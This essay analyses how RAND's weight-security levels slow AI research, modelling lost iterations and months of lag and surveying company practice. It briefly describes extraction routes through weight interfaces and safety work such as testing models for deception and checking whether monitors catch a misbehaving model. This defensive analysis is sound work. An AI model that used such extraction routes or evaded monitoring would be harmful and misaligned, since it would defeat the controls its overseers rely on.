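# How strict security for AI model weights slows research, and how large the cost is

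## What weight security asks of the people who build AI models

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns during training. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fixed design (its architecture) and a very long list of these numbers, and anyone who has both can run the model without its developer. Weight security is the set of measures a company takes to stop outsiders and its own staff from copying the list. Most of these measures restrict people: fewer employees may access the weights, fewer copies exist, more actions need approval, and some work moves to machines with no internet connection. These restrictions also apply to the researchers who improve the models, so they can slow research.

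### Why anyone would steal a file of numbers

A frontier model costs a great deal to make but very little to run once stolen. RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. Rebuilding such a model from scratch would take computing power, training data and engineering know-how. A thief who has the weights also needs the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is small, familiar to many employees and perhaps possible to infer from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

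The developer also cannot monitor a stolen copy for misuse or cut off its users, and the thief can remove the safety training added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the conference talk *Security*.

RAND estimated that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes and expected later models to be substantially larger. This size helps defenders because terabytes have to leave over a cable or on a drive, which takes time and leaves traces. An employee can memorize a trade secret, and Thiergart noted that a valuable algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Many of the measures below therefore concern the number of copies of the weights and the speed at which data can leave. But RAND warned against relying on the raw file size. A thief could keep only four bits of each weight and still have a decent model, and for some architectures the theft of even a quarter of the weights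 might be dangerous. RAND advised assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then estimated the minimum security measures needed to hold off each class. Companies and policy writers now use the resulting scale, SL1 to SL5, as a common vocabulary. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND offers these lists of measures as benchmarks for comparison, not as a complete standard.

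| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | What a researcher would notice |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login; only relevant groups of staff can reach the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; researchers may still copy them between internal servers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No private copies; access through restricted interfaces; caps on the number of people with flexible access |
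| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; at least 24 hours before a change to the weight-interface code takes effect; only software from a reviewed list |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights for research sit on a completely isolated network; staff work there in person and never alone |

Up to SL2, researchers' habits change little. RAND accepts at this level that untracked copies of the weights may exist on the internal network, because researchers copy them to other servers to use them there. Every copy must meet the same rules on encryption and access control. The daily inconvenience is a hardware security key, which staff must use again for a sensitive action if more than a short time (RAND suggests 60 seconds) has passed since they last used it.

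SL3 changes how researchers work because it also guards against the company's own employees. Researchers can no longer freely copy the weights. They use a copy-resistant interface, which lets them run, query or fine-tune a model without reading out its weights. RAND caps more flexible access at 100 people for running arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, 50 for working with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 for making copies. At least two people must approve updates to sensitive code. Security staff must review sensitive actions before they go ahead, which RAND concedes "may introduce a significant delay".

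RAND judges that the compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency become significantly larger at SL4 than at any lower level. One of them is a limit on outgoing data, for which RAND's example is a cap, built into the hardware, of 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year across all connections. For a one-terabyte model, the protected machines could send the outside world 50 gigabytes a year in total, or about 137 megabytes a day. The list of permitted software may be a greater burden for researchers who are used to installing a new open-source library in a minute. RAND thought that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because each relies on so many other packages, and that a company would have to put very significant effort into securing them or writing its own replacement.

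Under SL5, the remaining direct work on the weights moves to an isolated (air-gapped) network, which has no connection to outside networks. RAND expected this work to include training and any research that needs direct access to the weights. Data is rarely taken out, and several people must approve each removal. Engineers may not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault, because security takes priority over keeping the system running. For serving customers, RAND proposed sealed hardware that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device, and in 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach SL5.

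### Which tasks need the weights themselves

How much these security restrictions affect a researcher depends on her work. According to RAND, most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights. The main research tasks fit this view, with some important exceptions.

Weight security is easy to reconcile with research that only requires running the model. A researcher who tests a model on a set of questions, or has it generate data or write code, needs to send text in and get text back, sometimes with the scores the model gave each possible next token. She doesn't need to see the weights, so a fast, reliable interface that passes only text and scores serves her about as well as having the weights file.

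Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, such as on new examples or with rewards for good answers. This changes the weights, but the researcher doesn't need to be able to read them. RAND sketches two narrow channels that would let her fine-tune the model while the weights stay where they are. She would use the first to send input in numerical form and receive the output of the model's last layer. She would use the second to send gradients for that layer (numbers that describe how its output should change) and receive the corresponding gradients for the input.

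Small conveniences can undo the protection. A function that returns a single weight by its position can leak the whole model if a user calls it billions of times. RAND also gives a less obvious example, in which an engineer extracts the weights by running the model with any loss function she chooses (the formula that scores a model's errors) and seeing the resulting score. Researchers routinely try new loss functions, so a safe interface has to restrict some of the freedom their experiments depend on, and the security team has to review each new function before researchers can use it.

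Training a model from scratch constantly uses every weight, so the training machines must hold them all. The people supervising the run mostly need its measurements and logs rather than the weights, at least until something breaks. RAND left open whether a company could ever train a large model inside the sealed hardware it proposed, which is one reason it put training on the isolated network.

Strict weight security most hinders researchers who study a model's internals (interpretability) and engineers who debug models at the same depth. Much of their existing software, as currently used, gives the user the full weights, and RAND says these workflows meet none of its SL3 options. They could still do this work on an isolated computer in a guarded room, where they may run any code as long as no storage device enters or leaves. RAND calls this approach promising for work that needs the most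 flexibility, but acknowledges that it costs more and is harder to scale.

A good deal of AI research also happens on small models that aren't worth stealing. RAND's benchmarks for the research environment cover only work on large trained models, so the rules on weights need not slow experiments on small ones. However, a researcher who runs a small model on the same locked-down machines would still be restricted by the software list.

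### Lost research, money and lead time

A research iteration is one round of having an idea, writing code, running an experiment, reading the result and choosing the next step. The iteration time is the calendar time a round takes, including waiting. The productivity cost of a security measure is the research or engineering output a company loses because of it.

Slowing research is different from spending money on security, and a measure can do a lot of one and little of the other. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes a security team of about 100 people, whom the company must pay but a researcher may never meet. The 24-hour wait before a change to the weight-interface code costs almost nothing, yet anyone whose experiment depends on that change loses a day. For some measures, the effect depends on who does the work. If a company needs a secure replacement for a machine-learning platform, it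 can spend money on new engineers to write it, or it can delay research by taking its research engineers off their projects.

Lead time is separate from lost productivity. RAND thought that some of the work needed for SL5, such as rethinking how companies build data centres, might take years. A company can do much of that preparation while its researchers carry on as before, and the daily friction starts only when the rules take effect. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 50 participants from AI companies, data-centre operators and the national security world, wants US companies to prepare early enough that they can put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. If the group succeeds, most of the lead time will have passed before a company makes that decision, but its researchers will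 still lose productivity once the rules take effect.

So a person who calls strict security "too expensive" may mean any of these, and the remedies differ. Investors can supply money and companies can plan early for lead times, but neither recovers the days researchers spend waiting for approval. The remaining questions are how much each of these measures slows research and whether the loss is large enough to decide what companies do. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes (giving each person only the information that their own task requires) would carry "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. This is an expert's judgement without a measurement behind it, and the experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how burdensome such measures would be. The size of the slowdown matters for policy because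 companies compete. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online essay on company safety claims, argues that real assurance would require SL5 and that even a safety-minded company should not adopt it alone, partly because of pressure from less careful rivals.

### Where companies stand

No AI company publishes an audited security level, so the available estimates come from outsiders. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few had perhaps started on SL4 measures and some were still much lower. She also said that researchers sometimes kept weights on their laptops, which does not meet RAND's benchmark for SL2 or above.

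A year later, the estimate was about one level higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates the frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credits Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with progress towards another, limiting outgoing data. Anthropic enforces that limit in the network, whereas RAND calls for enforcing it in hardware. The essay also describes an April 2026 incident in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The incident is a reason to consider the SL3 rating generous, although reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights.

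Anthropic's own statements roughly fit the estimate. The company describes the security side of its ASL-3 standard (a level on its own scale, which does not match RAND's numbering) as protection against attackers other than states. The measures it lists include controls on outgoing bandwidth and two-party authorisation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) places Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, under those protections. The company's recommendations to the industry go further. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, that these recommendations name RAND's SL4.

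If these estimates are about right, researchers at the leading companies already have some experience of restricted access and second approvals. None is known to have worked under the full SL4 benchmark, let alone SL5. Any estimate of how much research would be lost under SL4 or SL5 is therefore a forecast, or an analogy with another field that has tried similar measures.

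## How added waiting turns into slower research

A rule that makes a researcher wait a day for approval may delay her research by less than a day if she has other work to do, or it may stop her whole project until the approval comes. A simple model can separate these cases, starting from the length of one research iteration and ending with how many months a company falls behind. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative rather than measured.

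### The length of an iteration

Suppose an iteration takes T working days without security rules, and a rule adds a wait of d days to a share q of iterations. The average iteration then takes T + qd days.

If T = 3, q = 0.4 and d = 1, the new iteration time is 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 days. In a year of 250 working days, the researcher completes about 74 iterations instead of 83, or 12% fewer. The one-day wait is realistic, since RAND's SL4 benchmark includes one for changes to the weight-interface code, but the 40% is made up.

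The share of iterations lost is qd / (T + qd), so a rare long wait and a frequent short one can have the same effect. A one-day wait on 40% of iterations loses as many iterations as a wait of about three hours on every one. A fixed delay slows research more when iterations are short. With the one-day wait on 40% of iterations, a team whose iterations take ten days would lose only 4% of them, while a team with one-day iterations would lose 29%.

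### Filling the gap with other experiments

The 12% figure applies to a researcher who does nothing useful while she waits, but many researchers have several experiments in progress. Suppose each three-day iteration takes one day of the researcher's own work and two days for the machines to run the experiment. With three independent experiments in progress, she finishes one iteration a day on average, which takes all her time. Under the new rule, each iteration takes 3.4 days, so the three experiments yield only 3 / 3.4 = 0.88 iterations a day, the same 12% loss. If she starts a fourth experiment, the four could yield 1.18 iterations a day. She has time for only one a day, so she is back to her original rate and loses nothing.

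The fourth experiment doesn't speed up the other three, though. Each still needs 3.4 days per iteration, so a project of ten iterations, each depending on the previous result, takes 34 days instead of 30, however busy the researcher is in between. An engineer tracing a fault in a large model works like this, because she can't choose the next test until she has seen the result of the last one. She could start every plausible follow-up in advance, but she would use computing power on runs she then throws away.

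In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this limit the "serial depth" of experiments. More computing power lets a company run more experiments side by side, but some steps must wait for earlier ones to finish. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. He is writing about AI systems that do research by themselves, but the argument applies equally to people waiting for an approval. He also notes that repeating the same research adds almost nothing. The fourth experiment therefore makes up for the delay only if it tests something new, and a researcher who started with her best ideas will have a weaker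 one left for it.

### What the formula leaves out

Switching between experiments takes effort. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment about AI companies with less time to work, suggests that people get more than fifty times as much done in a year as in a week because of start-up time and context switching. This is an intuition, but switching time is easy to add to the model. If each wait takes a further quarter of a day because the researcher has to find her place again, the iteration time rises to 3 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 3.5 days, and the loss to 14%. The researcher with four experiments now slows down too. Her own work per iteration grows from 1 day to 1.1 days on average, so she completes 9% fewer iterations even though she is never idle.

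Waiting also prevents some experiments from happening. A researcher who wants to check a hunch in an afternoon may drop the idea if she first has to wait a day for permission. The formula and the company's approval records include only the iterations that people carry out. If researchers avoid everything that needs approval, q falls and the records show little waiting, even though the company has lost those experiments. It probably loses a smaller share of its research value than of its experiments, since people tend to give up their least promising ideas first. A wait can even lead to better choices. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by designing and selecting them more carefully.

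If a rule forbids a kind of work outright, no value of d describes the delay, and the loss depends on the best substitute. For example, an interpretability researcher who is no longer allowed to access a large model's weights might study a small model instead. She loses whatever she can't learn from the small model, which could be nothing or everything the study was meant to find out.

### From fewer iterations to slower progress

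A company that completes 12% fewer iterations doesn't necessarily make 12% less progress, because its research also depends on computing power (compute, for short). Economists often describe such a combination with a Cobb–Douglas production function:

output = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a measures how strongly output responds to labour. If a is 0.5, 1% more labour yields about 0.5% more output. "Labour" here means effective labour, the work researchers get done, so it falls when they spend time waiting.

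If security rules reduce a company's effective labour by 20% while its compute stays the same, then with a = 0.5, output falls to 0.8^0.5 = 0.894 of its former level, a loss of about 11%. If progress is proportional to output, the company makes 10.7 months of progress in a year, about 1.3 months less than it would have made without the rules. A 20% loss is severe, since with three-day iterations and no other work to fill the gaps, it would require an average wait of three quarters of a day per iteration. The 12% loss from the earlier example lowers output by 6%, or 0.7 months of progress a year.

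These figures assume that the rules slow down every researcher, but most research tasks don't need direct access to the weights. If only 30% of the staff lose 12% of their iterations, the company loses 3.5% of its labour and 1.8% of its output, which puts it about six days behind after a year. This estimate is too low if the other 70% depend on the slowed group. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, treats research tasks as complements, meaning that a shortage of one kind of work makes the other kinds less productive. For example, if the whole company is waiting for a few engineers to repair its main model, any delay to their work holds up everyone else.

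The loss would be larger if waiting left chips idle as well as people. Labour and compute would each fall by 20%, so output would also fall by 20% and the company would end the year 2.4 months behind. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments already use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. They estimate that the final runs for released models took only about 10% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Most of the money goes to experiments and other exploratory work, where waiting can leave chips idle. A company can avoid much of this idle time by lending the chips to another team, if its security rules allow it.

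### How much weight to give labour

The exponent of 0.5 is a convenient middle value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on how AI might speed up AI research, describes a way to estimate the exponent from spending. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's exponent equals its share of the cost, because otherwise the company could get more research by moving money from one input to the other. Companies may misjudge how to divide their budgets, in which case the shares reflect only their beliefs about the value of each input.

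Estimates of labour's share differ widely. Labour makes up about 70% of R&D spending in general, according to US National Science Foundation data that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses to set its exponent. For AI specifically, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were around a third of the cost of training models. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives compute an exponent of about two thirds, which is consistent with a labour share of about a third.

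OpenAI's 2024 spending gives two more values for labour's share. Whitfill cites a press report that the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes the share 41%. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total R&D compute spending that year, including training, at about $5 billion, which would lower the share to 12%. Epoch AI's figure is based on documents from September 2024, so the last quarter's spending is a projection.

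| Exponent on labour | Basis | Output lost if effective labour falls 20% | Months behind after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Labour's share of R&D spending in general | 14% | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | Equal weights | 11% | 1.3 |
| 0.41 | OpenAI salaries against research compute, 2024 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 0.33 | Salaries' share of the cost of training AI models | 7% | 0.9 |
| 0.12 | OpenAI salaries against all R&D compute, 2024 | 3% | 0.3 |

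The two OpenAI exponents are probably too low, because AI companies also pay their staff in shares. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40% of total pay at such companies. If the $700 million covers salary alone, that assumption raises the exponents to 0.64 and 0.26.

Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment offers a rough check that doesn't rely on spending. They imagine a company with the usual compute but one fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and no researchers of above-average ability. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that it would make at most about a tenth of the normal progress. Under their assumption about how well research divides among more people, this company has about 150 times less effective labour. Leaving aside the loss of the best researchers, a tenfold loss of progress then corresponds to an exponent of about 0.46. This is near the middle of the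 table, though it rests on a guess by people who know the field.

### When labour or compute is the tighter limit

In the Cobb–Douglas formula, labour and compute are moderately good substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, the scarcer one limits output. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farm with a hundredth of the water would produce far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Similarly, a company whose researchers already queue for chips loses little when some of them wait for an approval instead, but a company whose chips stand idle for lack of people could lose the full 20% of its output.

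The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and at 0 neither can replace the other at all. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, and their two models gave incompatible results. In the baseline model the elasticity is 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. The second model counts how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company can run, and its elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means labour and compute are almost perfect complements.

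The gap exists because models grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute became much cheaper. The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, and their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. They urge caution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

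Other work hasn't settled the matter either. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the worry that, because progress needs compute-heavy experiments, extra labour stops helping beyond some point. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the field is close to that point, because the compute available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and research has progressed throughout. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute among several possible bottlenecks. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, two of these researchers wrote that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming.

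Much of this dispute matters less for weight security, because it is mainly about what would happen if AI systems multiplied research labour many times over. For a loss of one fifth, the estimates are similar. With equal weights on both inputs, output falls by 10% if the elasticity is 2.58 and by 11% if it is 0.5, which is almost the same as under Cobb–Douglas. The results differ much only when the elasticity is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. The scarce input is then the near-frontier experiment, which is the kind that strict weight security affects most. A company in that position would lose little research output if its researchers had to wait, but much more if a large group of chips sat idle.

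Progress may instead be limited by a long chain of experiments that people must do in order, rather than by labour or compute. In that case the exponent doesn't matter, and lengthening each iteration from 3 to 3.4 days slows progress by the full 12%. The company falls 1.4 months behind in a year, twice as much as with an exponent of 0.5. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and other inputs has usually been the more important limit, but he says hardly anyone has studied the question.

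### How the lag develops after the first year

The total delay would grow by 1.3 months every year if research effort stayed constant, but AI companies keep adding people and chips. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples every year and that ideas get harder to find, so that a company needs growing effort just to keep up its pace. A company that loses 11% of its effort is then always about 1.2 months behind the level of effort it would otherwise have. Its research results eventually trail by the same 1.2 months, and the lag stops growing. If effort grew by only 50% a year, the lag would settle at about 3.3 months.

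AI research assistants could lengthen the lag, because a company with weaker models also has weaker assistants. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. They calculate that 15% per point would be enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Below that threshold, the feedback enlarges a lag but doesn't make it grow without limit. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose".

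A lag in research causes a smaller lag in the models themselves, because models also improve as companies train them with more compute, and waiting for approval doesn't slow the construction of a data centre. The historical estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and a four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. On those figures, algorithms account for about two fifths of the combined growth. A company that is 1.3 months behind on algorithms but on schedule with its training compute would therefore be only about half a month behind overall. The overall lag would be longer if the security rules also delayed the training runs, as moving them to an isolated network might.

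### Why the same wait may cost more in future

Researchers increasingly work with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes on his blog shows the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. If agents do most of the coding, iterations get shorter and a fixed wait takes up a larger part of them. Suppose an agent cuts the researcher's work from one day to a quarter of a day, while the experiment still takes two days to run. The iteration time falls from 3 to 2.25 days, and the same rule now reduces the number of iterations by 15% instead of 12%. For small experiments that take half a day from start to finish, the reduction would be 44%.

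Agents also make it easier to use the waiting time, because one researcher can supervise more experiments at once. This helps when the experiments are independent. When each result decides the next step, agents speed up the coding, but the researcher still has to wait the full day for permission.

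## Fewer people with access and fewer copies of the weights

RAND warned that one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can undo the protection of all the others. A company that wants to prevent theft therefore keeps fewer copies, and then gives fewer people access to them. Both changes affect researchers who are used to handling the weights like any other large file.

### From a private copy to a shared system

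The company first moves the weights onto a few servers that it monitors. Under SL2, researchers can still keep private copies, but the company either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches its network for them. Under SL3, it removes the private copies and keeps the weights in a few central stores, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, on machines that aren't used for less secure work. Permissions expire unless renewed. Anyone who wants another full copy, for instance for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

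A researcher who studies how a model's behaviour changes during training works with checkpoints, the copies of the weights that training software saves at intervals. Before the new rules, she could copy each checkpoint to her own server, which takes about 13 minutes for a one-terabyte file on a 10-gigabit connection. There she could run any code she liked, restart it when it crashed and keep old checkpoints as long as she had disk space.

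Under SL3, a researcher takes longer to get started because she has to explain why she needs access and wait for someone to grant it. She then requests time on the shared research system and waits her turn. If the system lacks a function she needs, she has to ask the security team to review a new one, whereas before she might have written it herself that afternoon. She can repeat an experiment from two months ago only if the central store still has the checkpoint it used. The experiment itself runs as fast as before, and her work on small models doesn't change. She may save some time because a central team now sets up each new model and fixes it when it breaks.

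Standard queueing theory gives a rough idea of the wait for the shared system. If jobs arrive at random, vary widely in length and run one at a time, then

average wait = average job length × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the system is busy. For two-hour jobs, the average wait is two hours if the system is busy half the time, eight hours at 80% and 18 hours at 90%. A company can shorten the queue by giving the research system more chips than it needs on an average day. This part of the delay is therefore mostly a matter of money, provided the company has chips to spare.

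### How many people should have access

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted the weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND doesn't report how many took each side.

A shorter access list reduces the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or of losing control of their account to someone who will. The chance of at least one such event in a year is then 63% with 1,000 people on the list, about 10% with 100, and 2% with 20. RAND notes that a shorter list also helps against outsiders, because some of them get in by posing as employees.

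The same numbers also support the case against very short access lists. Going from 1,000 people to 100 removes most of the risk, while going from 100 to 20 removes less than eight percentage points and shuts out 80 people who presumably had a reason to be on the list. Cutting the list to 20 may also be infeasible if a company needs more than a few dozen engineers to keep its training and customer systems running day and night. And it may be unnecessary if the people on the list can use the weights but can't copy them.

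Part of the dispute depends on what counts as access. RAND's SL3 caps allow 20 people to copy the weights, already in the low tens, but allow 100 people to run any code on them with limited output. An expert who wants very few people to be able to copy the weights could accept many more having restricted use.

The length of the longer list still matters. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take 1 gigabyte of results a month out of the protected system. By RAND's rule of thumb for effective size, a thief might need only a tenth of a one-terabyte model, or 100 gigabytes. One researcher would need more than eight years to take that much, but an attacker who controlled 50 researchers' accounts would need two months. A company can prevent this by capping everyone's combined output, as RAND also suggests, but each additional researcher then leaves less for the others.

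A cap on the number of people with access is hardest on occasional users. If 300 researchers each need flexible access for one month a year, on average only 25 need it at a time, so a cap of 100 is ample as long as permissions rotate. If the same 100 people keep access all year, the other 200 have to ask a colleague to run their experiments. Rotation weakens security, because over the year all 300 people will have had a chance to steal the weights.

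### What copy-resistant interfaces recover

RAND argues that companies can significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity by using more restricted interfaces to the weights. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). He accepts that cutting access makes it harder for some people to contribute, but says that almost no uses of AI, even by the companies' own researchers, require direct access to the weights. Outside customers already query and sometimes fine-tune models without being able to take the weights.

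If he is right, an interface can recover most of the lost time. Suppose each of a researcher's iterations takes three days and uses the large model. If she has to wait an extra day each time for a colleague with access to run the experiment, she completes 25% fewer iterations. If an interface handles nine out of ten iterations with no wait, the average iteration takes 3.1 days and she completes only 3% fewer. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends almost entirely on the share of her work that the interface covers.

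The interface also has to be fast. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how quickly anyone can query a model with one set of credentials. RAND mentions a limit of 100 tokens per second, which would make stealing a model through its answers take months. At that rate, a researcher who asks a model 10,000 questions and gets answers of 2,000 tokens each would need 2.3 days to get all 20 million tokens. A company would probably give its own researchers a higher limit, but it would then have to watch their queries more closely.

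Some tasks are poorly suited to these interfaces, no matter how fast the interfaces are. RAND's fine-tuning interface gives access only to the model's input and last layer, so researchers can't use it to insert new layers, merge two models, shrink a model by removing weights, or subtract one checkpoint from another to see what training changed.

The monthly quota of 1 gigabyte is more flexible, since it lets researchers run any code, but it suits some much better than others. A gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of text, more than most people could use. But an interpretability researcher may want to save the model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. For a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer, that comes to 2 megabytes per token, so she would use up her quota after 500 tokens, about a page of text. She could analyse the activity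 inside the protected system and take out only a summary, but she would need to know what to look for. Her other option is to work on an isolated network.

Someone also has to build the interfaces. Brundage acknowledges that badly designed ones have let users steal parts of a model, though he thinks engineers can solve this. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for public, well-documented designs with worked examples, so that each company doesn't have to create its own. Until such designs exist, a company that cuts access before building a good interface will leave its researchers without either for a while.

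### Whether safety research loses more

Some people who work on AI safety expect strict security to slow their research more than it slows capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. They argue that the field has no general theory of how to make an AI system safe, so most safety researchers experiment on the most capable model they can get, for example by testing a new kind of safety training or looking for ways around a monitoring system. This work requires many people to have access to the newest models and freedom to try unusual experiments, but those are the models a company has most reason to lock up.

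Sorting typical research tasks by the access they need gives only partial support to this argument:

| Task | Main purpose | How well a copy-resistant interface serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous or deceptive behaviour | Safety | Well, if it accepts harmful prompts |
| Checking whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model | Safety | Well |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Safety | Fairly well |
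| Studying a model's internals | Mostly safety | Badly |
| Training a model to write better code | Capabilities | Fairly well |
| Comparing new designs on small models | Capabilities | Not needed |
| Shrinking a model so that it runs more cheaply | Capabilities | Badly |
| Tracing a fault in a large training run | Capabilities | Badly |

Much safety research consists of running and fine-tuning models, which many people need to be able to do, but they don't need access to the weights. A company can give hundreds of people a text interface to its newest model at little risk to the weights. Some capabilities work requires the weights as much as interpretability research does.

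The argument is stronger when it comes to substitutes. A researcher comparing new designs can often learn what she needs from a small model, but a safety researcher can't find out whether the newest model deceives its users by studying a small model that isn't capable of such deception. So if both lose access to the large model for a month, the safety researcher is probably set back more.

Some security rules also unintentionally restrict the work of safety researchers. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for companies to detect and block prompts that ask for dangerous content or try to bypass a model's safety training, and to suspend accounts after severe attempts. For sufficiently capable models, RAND says there should be no separate interface that avoids these checks. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards routinely sends such prompts, so her company would have to either make an exception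 for her, which weakens the rule, or keep unlocking her account.

How much safety research loses also depends on who gets the limited places on the access list. Engineers who shrink models have a strong claim because their work saves the company money on every query. Interpretability researchers might have to wait unless the company reserves places for them, though only a few dozen might be enough for a whole team. The claim that safety research suffers more is therefore plausible for studies of model internals and tests with harmful prompts, but weak for most other safety work if the interfaces are good.

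### Limits on what people may know

A company can restrict who is able to copy a model's weights and still let its researchers discuss the model's design, training data and results. Compartmentalisation, which was used in the Manhattan Project, goes further and limits what each person may know. A company might use it to protect its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make its models better or cheaper to train.

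OpenAI has tried a form of this called information tenting. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened control of sensitive information. The effort accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained in part on ChatGPT's answers. Tenting can't prevent this kind of copying, since anyone who can use ChatGPT can collect its answers.

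OpenAI set up the best-known tent before DeepSeek's release, while developing its o1 model in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later refined the policy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but doesn't estimate by how much. These complaints show that people found the tent a hindrance, but not that it delayed o1.

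Outside the tents, OpenAI seems to have remained quite open. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from late 2026 republished by NDTV, describes a single repository that holds most of the company's code. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared one doesn't contain the model weights. The company could therefore restrict its weights and a few projects while most of its researchers kept reading each other's code.

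RAND also treats the two kinds of protection separately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five security levels for insights, to go with RAND's five levels for weights. A company that wants to protect its insights must first protect its weights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. But it can protect its weights without first protecting its insights, and it might reasonably choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. At level 2, researchers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it, and managers rather than software enforce the rule.

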